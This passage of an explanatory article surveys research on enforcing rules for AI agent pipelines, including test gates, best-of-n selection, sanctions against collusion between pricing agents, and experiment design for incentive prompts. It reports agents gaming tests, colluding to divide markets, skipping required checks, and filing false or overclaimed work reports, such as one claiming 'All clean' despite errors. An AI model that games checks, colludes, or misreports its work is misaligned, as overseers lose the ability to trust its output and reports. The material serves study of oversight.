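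When the rule is a gate, the orchestrator runs the tests, reads the result and keeps the task open if any test fails. It relies on a log that the writer did not produce instead of the writer's own account. The writer could still pass the gate by weakening the tests, so the orchestrator needs a copy of the tests that the writer can't edit. The gate also can't detect a fault that no test covers. If nobody wrote a test for February 29, a converter that crashes on that date will pass.

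### Does naming a testing technique help?

A gate that relies on tests is only as reliable as those tests, and in many projects agents write them too. In 2026, Luu ran an experiment to see whether telling an agent to use particular techniques leads to more correct programs. Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had to implement the compression format Zstd in Rust. There were 26 versions of the prompt, including one with no advice about testing, and four longer skill files. Each version had 80 runs at medium reasoning effort and 80 at a very high setting. The main measure was how often a program passed every test in a hidden set.

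No technique clearly stood out, and the prompt with no testing advice did well above average. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher, but Luu could not distinguish those runs from runs without it. Test-driven development, in which a programmer writes each test before the code it checks, did worse than no advice. Agents told to use it wrote twice as many tests, and in 67 of 160 runs they had a failing test before writing much of the program, which never happened without advice. However, more of their tests used easy inputs, such as four identical streams of data.

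Agents told to use other techniques often followed the instruction only superficially:

- With tools for mathematical proof, they mostly proved simple facts unrelated to the likely bugs. One proof assumed three statements and concluded the same three.
- Differential testing compares independent versions of a program. No agent wrote two full versions, and some wrote the same mistake into both halves of a comparison.
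- Fuzzing feeds a program random inputs. Most of these were invalid, so the program rejected them at once. In the 10 runs of 160 where agents generated random inputs with a valid structure, they found real bugs about half the time.

Zstd stores some data in reverse order, and agents often forgot to reverse it. Several agents tested their programs with input that reads the same in both directions, so the faulty programs passed. One agent had listed the reversal as a risk and audited its work. These programs would have passed a gate that relied on the agents' own tests, but they failed Luu's hidden tests.

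The best score came from a short skill file by Luu that told agents to predict likely mistakes and choose inputs on which right and wrong programs give different results. Agents almost never followed its instruction to recheck risky parts in a fresh context. Luu warns against reading much into the ranking, which comes mainly from one task and one model. The experiment is stronger evidence that naming a technique does not make an agent use it well.

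### Keeping the best of several outputs

An orchestrator can also have several agents do the same task and keep the output with the highest score. This can improve the result even if no agent cares about the score or knows that it exists.

This makes selection attractive to a developer who has found that promising agents points does nothing. But selection favors any draft that scores well, including one that does so without doing the work. In the invented example below, 5% of drafts cheat by recognizing the test inputs, and the orchestrator keeps the first draft that passes.

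| Task | Correct drafts | Drafts that pass by cheating | Drafts that fail | Share of passing drafts that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 30% | 5% | 65% | 14% |
| Hard | 2% | 5% | 93% | 71% |

A developer who asks for one draft of the hard task gets one that passes by cheating 5% of the time. With ten independent drafts, at least one passes in about 52% of runs, and the developer receives a cheat in about 37% of all runs. The increase comes from the orchestrator making more attempts and discarding the honest failures, and no agent has become less honest.

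A faulty test makes this worse. In Vaid's experiments, every correct program failed one of the tests, and about 7% of agents working alone cheated. If an orchestrator had made 20 independent attempts and kept only programs that passed every test, at least one program would have passed about 77% of the time, and every program it kept would have been a cheat. Hiding some tests from the agents makes such cheating harder, and an orchestrator that may return no answer has less reason to accept a suspicious one.

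### A written ban against an enforced sanction

Markets run by agents allow a direct comparison between forbidding something and penalizing it. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), agents running two firms chose how much of two products to make over many rounds. The price of each product fell as the firms made more of it. Each agent aimed to maximize its firm's long-run profit, and the firms could collude by dividing the products between them, one each.

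Some firms had no rule against this, and others had a notice in their prompts that prohibited collusion and market division and warned of possible monitoring. In the enforced version, a program looked for signs of market division in the public sales data, using fixed thresholds and no language model. Its rules formed a "governance graph", a public list of the statuses a firm can have and the events that move it from one to another. A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and could finally lose the right to produce for several rounds. It regained its standing if its conduct improved.

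The table gives results for 90 runs of each version, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash separately and in pairs.

| Measure | No rule | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level (0–4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The sanctions reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, while the ban had small and inconsistent effects. A simple condition explains when a profit-maximizing firm should give up colluding. If $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from collusion in a round, $p$ the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction, and $S$ the expected loss from that sanction, it needs

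$$pS \ge \Delta\pi.$$

If collusion earns an extra $100 and the program acts on it a quarter of the time, the expected loss when it acts has to be at least $400. A ban with no penalty sets $S$ to zero, so it can work only if the agent follows instructions even when that reduces its profit.

The fines may not have caused all of the improvement. In the enforced version, each firm also received a notice every round that gave its status and advised it to diversify its production. No version included these notices without the fines. The collusion level was also based on the same two signs of market division that the enforcement program used, so firms could have learned to avoid those signs in particular. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines themselves may account for some of that fall.

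Written bans sometimes work. Keppo and colleagues told sellers running on GPT-5 Mini to avoid collusion in a pricing game, and prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to cost. There were only five runs. In the market-division experiment, the same model colluded slightly more with a ban than without one. A likely reason for the difference is that a seller can obey a ban on collusion by cutting its price, whereas specializing in one product may seem like ordinary business. Another is that the market-division ban also told firms to maximize their own profit.

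*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* compared a warning with a penalty in a single pricing market. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, prices averaged 0.57 when the sellers' prompt stressed long-run profit. A warning about monitoring lowered the average to 0.24. A penalty that grew with persistent overcharging lowered it to 0.08, although nobody told the agents about the penalty and they saw only their reduced profits. Adding a third seller with random prices near the competitive level pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for that market. The ranking of these remedies is uncertain because each version had only seven runs, all with one model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

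*Breaking the Secret* (2026) studies simulated robot teams whose agents lose a deposit if they are caught colluding. It reports that larger deposits deterred collusion, and that all three models tested colluded every time when there was no deposit.

### A rule that nobody can follow

Some agents break a rule because its conditions are impossible to meet. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents checked code and then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log, but the logs were at least 2,000 characters long and messages could hold only 200. An agent that followed the rule therefore had to reject everything. However, agents earned 10 points only when their verdict matched the quality of the work, and the work was usually good. Pairs gradually began to accept each other's work without the log.

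Cahyono saved 15 such histories for each of three models and continued every one under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents then accepted work without the required log.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
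| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stopped and both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unexplained penalty had no significant effect. The penalty was weak, though, because it only canceled the 10 points for a correct acceptance, so accepting and rejecting a partner's good work both earned nothing. The agents also had only four more episodes to learn from it, whereas the pricing agents set prices for 300 periods. Naming the violation had a clear benefit with GPT-6-Luna but a much smaller one with the other models.

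The best remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit, the colluding agents accepted planted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Enforcing the original rule in code would have stopped the agents from ignoring it, but the pipeline would then have rejected all work, good and bad.

### Rewards and credit in training

Training can give a score more lasting force by using it to change a model's weights. For a team, this raises the problem of credit assignment, or deciding which agent's behavior deserves the reward. Suppose the writer is right 90% of the time and the reviewer approves everything. If both receive the team's reward, the reviewer earns as much as the writer and has little reason to start checking. One solution is to give agent $i$ a reward of

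$$D_i = R - R_{-i},$$

where $R$ is the team's result and $R_{-i}$ is the result of the same run with agent $i$'s contribution replaced by a standard one. A reviewer whose verdict makes no difference then earns nothing. The cost is an extra run, or at least an estimate, for each contribution.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys this research up to May 2026. Rewards can go to a whole team, an agent, a role, a turn or a single message, but only one of the 84 works surveyed explicitly estimated what would have happened without a particular message. An orchestrator also has to learn when to start agents, which ones to give work to, how they should communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. Zhang found no explicit method for training the decision to stop. The clearest public example of a trained orchestrator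 is Moonshot's Kimi Agent Swarm, which reportedly coordinated up to 100 agents at first and later up to 300. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their teams of coding agents but haven't said whether they train them to coordinate.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, built a reward that discourages agents from relying on their teammates' effort. Three small models worked in sequence, and agent $i$ received

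$$R_i = -\ell_i + \frac{\rho}{n}C - P\,\mathbf{1}(C<B) + \gamma\,\frac{c_i}{B}\,C.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the cost of agent $i$'s work, $C$ is the team's final score and $\rho/n$ is the agent's share of that score. If the team scores below the target $B$, every agent loses $P$. The last term, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards an agent more when both its own contribution $c_i$ and the team's result are good. Training used this reward to adjust a small controller that set how each model generated text.

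The mechanism raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 77% to 94% in a team of three copies of Qwen3-8B, each of which saw only the previous agent's work. But a single Qwen3-8B scored 89% without examples and 92% with a few, so much of the gain only made up for accuracy lost by using a team. The improvement on a general-knowledge exam, from 71% to 78%, is more convincing because a single model scored at most 67%.

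A reward for good results can also teach agents to skip checks. *PROVE* (2026) analyzes a game like Cahyono's, in which agents usually do better by accepting work without evidence. When agents do their tasks correctly 87% of the time, the penalty for bad outcomes needs a weight of about 11 to make checking worthwhile. The required weight grows without limit as the agents improve, because an agent that fails to check is punished less often when the work is better. The paper's remedy is to base the reward on verified evidence instead.

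### What enforcement costs

Extra checks use tokens whether or not they find anything. In Luu's experiment, the official skill file for one testing library raised the cost of a run by 26% at medium effort and 41% at very high effort, with no gain in correctness. Writing ten drafts and keeping the best costs roughly ten times as much as writing one.

Checks also cause delays. Luu worked at Centaur, a processor company whose full set of old tests took three months to run on its own cluster of machines. Engineers ran a selection of about ten minutes before each change, while around 1,000 machines kept running old tests and generating new ones. Running a few tests before each change and the rest continuously catches some faults later than running them all first would, but work can continue in the meantime.

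A gate with a sensible rule can still reject correct code. Suppose each of 100 tests independently fails by accident in 1% of runs, perhaps because a network connection is slow. A correct program would then pass all of them only about 37% of the time. Agents may spend hours trying to fix correct code, and if a developer tells the orchestrator to ignore occasional failures, passing the gate depends on the orchestrator's judgment again.

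Tests that miss the real goal are harder to notice because they still pass. Luu has tried having agents find and close the gaps in their own tests, but has not found a way that works without outside information. One of Luu's pipelines gets that information from customers. It turns a support request into a proposed fix and tries to add a test that would have caught the bug.

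## How to tell changed behavior from changed narration

A customer's complaint is useful evidence about a pipeline partly because no agent wrote it. Agents write most of what a developer sees. If the developer promises a reviewer agent points and then asks whether the promise made it more careful, its answer is generated like any other text and may not match the log of what it did.

### Reports of work that did not happen

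*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the sessions' logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). The paper also describes a related set of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. In one of these, the agent ran a code checker, kept only the output line that counted the files, and reported "All clean." That line can appear even when the checker finds errors, and a later check found one.

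Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files that fitted in their context windows. A program counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file completely. In 52.8% of those runs it claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. The researchers chose demanding reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so ordinary tasks should give lower rates.

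Some tests find less of this. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) ran 14 agent configurations 12 times each, and most never reported the job as done after taking a shortcut. Admissions also seem more reliable than claims of success. In one part of *AgentSWE* (2026), the logs contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

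Even an accurate report leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that agents' final reports in real coding sessions referred to about one action in eleven.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

A developer might check whether the points influenced a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested how well such reasoning reveals an influence. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

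The type of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5%. A rough keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. In a pipeline, the next agent often receives only the final answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. It also warns that a model may mention a hint that had no influence on its answer, for instance while checking that answer.

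Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, ran an experiment closer to a points scheme. Four models chose whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a product. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and inspecting the evidence deducted up to 60. Tafveez then selected decisions that seemed open to change, edited one feature of the prompt, and recorded the new decision and the model's explanation.

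Making inspection free changed at least 91% of the selected decisions not to inspect, and nearly every explanation mentioned the change. Presenting the evidence as a report to look for, instead of as scattered records, changed 48–80% of decisions, depending on the model, but only 20–68% of explanations mentioned it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, stating a higher probability of a problem changed only 30% of decisions, though more than 90% of explanations mentioned it. So whether a reviewer mentions its points may not show whether they affect its decisions.

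### Asking an agent what it will do

Asking an agent about its intentions can also influence its behavior, because the answers become part of its context. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models specific questions about how they would approach a task, then gave them the task. When the questions and task were in the same conversation, the models' stated intentions about going along with other people's opinions correlated with their behavior at 0.47. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation was −0.07. The self-descriptions stayed fairly stable, but the behavior changed when the earlier answers were no longer in context.

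Self-descriptions were more useful on an honesty task, which tested whether a model's confidence was well founded. The correlation on that task fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Giving the models personas generally made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations but did not make their behavior match those descriptions. *The Personality Illusion* similarly reports that an agreeable persona strongly raised self-reported agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on whether models gave in to a user's opinion.

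Asking a reviewer how strict it intends to be could therefore make it stricter for the rest of that conversation, so an experiment on the effect of points should leave the question out.

### Six changes to make to a stated incentive

Editing the prompt gives better evidence of what caused a model's behavior than asking the model does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated why the model Gemma misdescribed the output of a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the names were causing most of the errors.

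A developer can test a promise of ten points for each genuine fault in the same way:

| Change | Example | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Delete the sentence | If the reviewer does equally well in a large enough test, the promise adds little |
| Replace it with neutral text | A sentence of equal length about the project's history | If this works as well as the promise, the points are not the cause |
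| Reverse it | "You lose ten points for each genuine fault you report" | If the reviewer still finds more faults than with neutral text, the mention of faults or points matters, not the direction of the reward |
| Vary its size | Raise the penalty for a false report from half the reward to nine times the reward | If doubtful reports become rarer as the penalty grows, the reviewer is using the numbers |
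| Reword it | "Each real bug is worth ten points to you" | If the effect disappears, it depended on a phrase |
| Use another model | Repeat the test on a model from another developer | If the effect disappears, it may not survive a change of model |

Neutral text is necessary because any edit can disturb a model. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a model's partial reasoning with neutral filler. It found that a simpler test, counting how often decisions changed when the reasoning was disrupted, had greatly overstated the reasoning's effect, because much of the change came from disturbing the format.

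A reviewer that reports fewer faults under the reversed rule may be protecting its score, or it may have read the rule as an order to report less. Adding a version of the prompt that simply orders the reviewer to report less, with no points, helps separate the two explanations.

Varying the size means changing the ratio of reward to penalty, because that ratio sets the threshold, as it did for the skeptic in the bug hunt. A reviewer that only maximizes points should report any fault that is more than 1/3 likely to be real under the smaller penalty in the table, and more than 9/10 likely under the larger one. The models that Wang and colleagues tested showed almost no such shift when deciding whether to answer questions.

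Only the number should change between conditions. Tafveez's most severe level of harm also introduced bias against a protected group, so we can't attribute its effect to severity alone.

### Scoring against known faults

The scorer should not know which prompt produced a review, so the developer should first delete any mention of points from the review. The scorer also has to apply the same standard to every version. When Ji and colleagues tested personas, they wrote the checklists for expert depth from the request without a persona and used them for both versions.

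Planted faults give the scorer a known answer, as long as the faults are real and can be found. Smyth and colleagues checked that a model reported each planted fault when it saw only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the fault once they removed it.

The scoring can be wrong. After the runs for *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), the researchers discovered that their program had called every test without its inputs. This affected 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid. Young's figures also depend on the scoring method. A second method put overall acknowledgment at 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and for hints attributed to an expert, the two methods gave 97.3% and 53.9%. A developer who changed scoring methods between two prompts could mistake a gap like that for an effect of the points.

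### A points-based code review, worked through

Suppose a developer wants to know whether points help a code reviewer, and whether a separate context helps more. The writer agent drafts 1,600 small functions, and the developer confirms with tests that they work. A program then plants one known fault in each of 800 drafts and divides all the drafts at random among four versions of the review.

In the shared-context versions, the review request follows the writer's conversation, with the planted fault already in the draft. In the separate-context versions, the reviewer starts a new conversation with only the user's request and the draft. In each context, half of the reviews include the promise of points, and the other half include neutral text of the same length.

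A planted fault counts as found only if the reviewer identifies what is wrong and where. A report on a sound draft is false if nobody can reproduce the fault with a test. Each review is also measured by the number of tokens it uses. The results below are invented.

| Context | Added text | Planted faults found (of 200) | Sound drafts with a false report (of 200) | Tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
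| Shared | Neutral | 90 | 20 | 12,000 |
| Shared | Points | 110 | 50 | 15,000 |
| Separate | Neutral | 110 | 20 | 6,000 |
| Separate | Points | 130 | 50 | 9,000 |

Across both contexts, points raise the share of faults found from 50% to 60%. They also raise the share of sound drafts that get a false report from 10% to 25%, so the reviewer may have become more willing to report anything doubtful. Separating the contexts raises the share of faults found by the same amount, without more false reports and at a lower cost, so the developer should do that first.

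With the points, the reviewer finds 20 more faults in each context. If the points had helped only in the shared context, they would probably have been offsetting a model's leniency toward work it has just written. If only the reviewer's remarks about its own diligence had changed, the points would have affected only its narration.

### How many cases the test needs

To detect a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of independent cases needed in each arm (each of the two groups being compared) is about

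$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

At the 5% level, a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference, which makes $z_{\alpha/2}$ equal to 1.96. With 80% power, it detects a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time, which makes $z_{\beta}$ equal to 0.84. For a rise from 50% to 60%,

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.25+0.24)}{0.10^2} \approx 385.$$

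The design above has 400 faulty drafts reviewed with points and 400 without, and the same reviews are also used to compare the contexts. Testing whether points help 10 percentage points more in one context than in the other would take about four times as many faulty drafts.

Developers often try each prompt on a handful of cases. With ten faulty drafts per prompt, a promise that raised detection from 50% to 60% would catch more faults than the prompt without it in about 59% of trials, but a promise that did nothing would also do so in about 41%. A better score in such a trial is therefore very weak evidence that the promise worked. Much larger effects are easier to detect, and a rise from 50% to 80% takes about 36 cases per prompt.

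Running the same ten drafts many times doesn't solve the problem. If results on the same draft have a correlation of 0.5, 40 runs on each of ten drafts give about as much information about new drafts as 20 independent cases. Reviewing each draft under both prompts is a better way to save work. If 15% of the faults are found only under the prompt with points and 5% only under the prompt without them, about 155 drafts are enough.

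### Common errors

A common error is to credit a role with an improvement that came from extra computation. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them increased the share of runs that covered every file, but when a review with subagents was incomplete, the final report omitted this in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model. If each subagent had also been called a "senior auditor", a developer might have credited that title with the extra coverage. A fair test of the title uses the same number of agents and the same token budget with and without it. In the invented results above, the gain also came with 3,000 more tokens per review, so the developer should test the neutral prompt with the same budget.

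Another mistake is to let the reviewer's own model judge the results, since it may accept the same imaginary faults as real. Choosing a different model is not enough if the judge is lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of a model judge's verdicts by hand and found that it had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the logs did not support. They drew no conclusions from the judge's verdicts. Giving the judge a more specific task can help. Yang and colleagues built a detector that looks for known types of discrepancy, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. The same model caught 60% when given only a general question. Both studies used human labels to check how reliable the judge was.

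Developers can also tune a prompt on the cases they later use to test it. If they test ten useless wordings independently at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to work. They can avoid this by choosing the wording on one set of drafts and testing it once on another, preferably of a different kind. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which a method for making models' explanations more faithful gained 35 percentage points in the setting researchers usually test, but only 2 in a more general one.

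Finally, a test can show no effect because the agents were already doing as well as possible. When inspection was free and carried no obligations, all four of Tafveez's models inspected the evidence every time, so no wording could have increased the inspection rate. When inspection cost 60 points, telling the models that they would have to fix any problem they found, at the risk of delay or cancellation, raised the rate from 33% to 55% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 96% for Claude Opus 4.8. A developer testing the effect of points should therefore plant faults that the reviewer finds about half the time when no points are offered.
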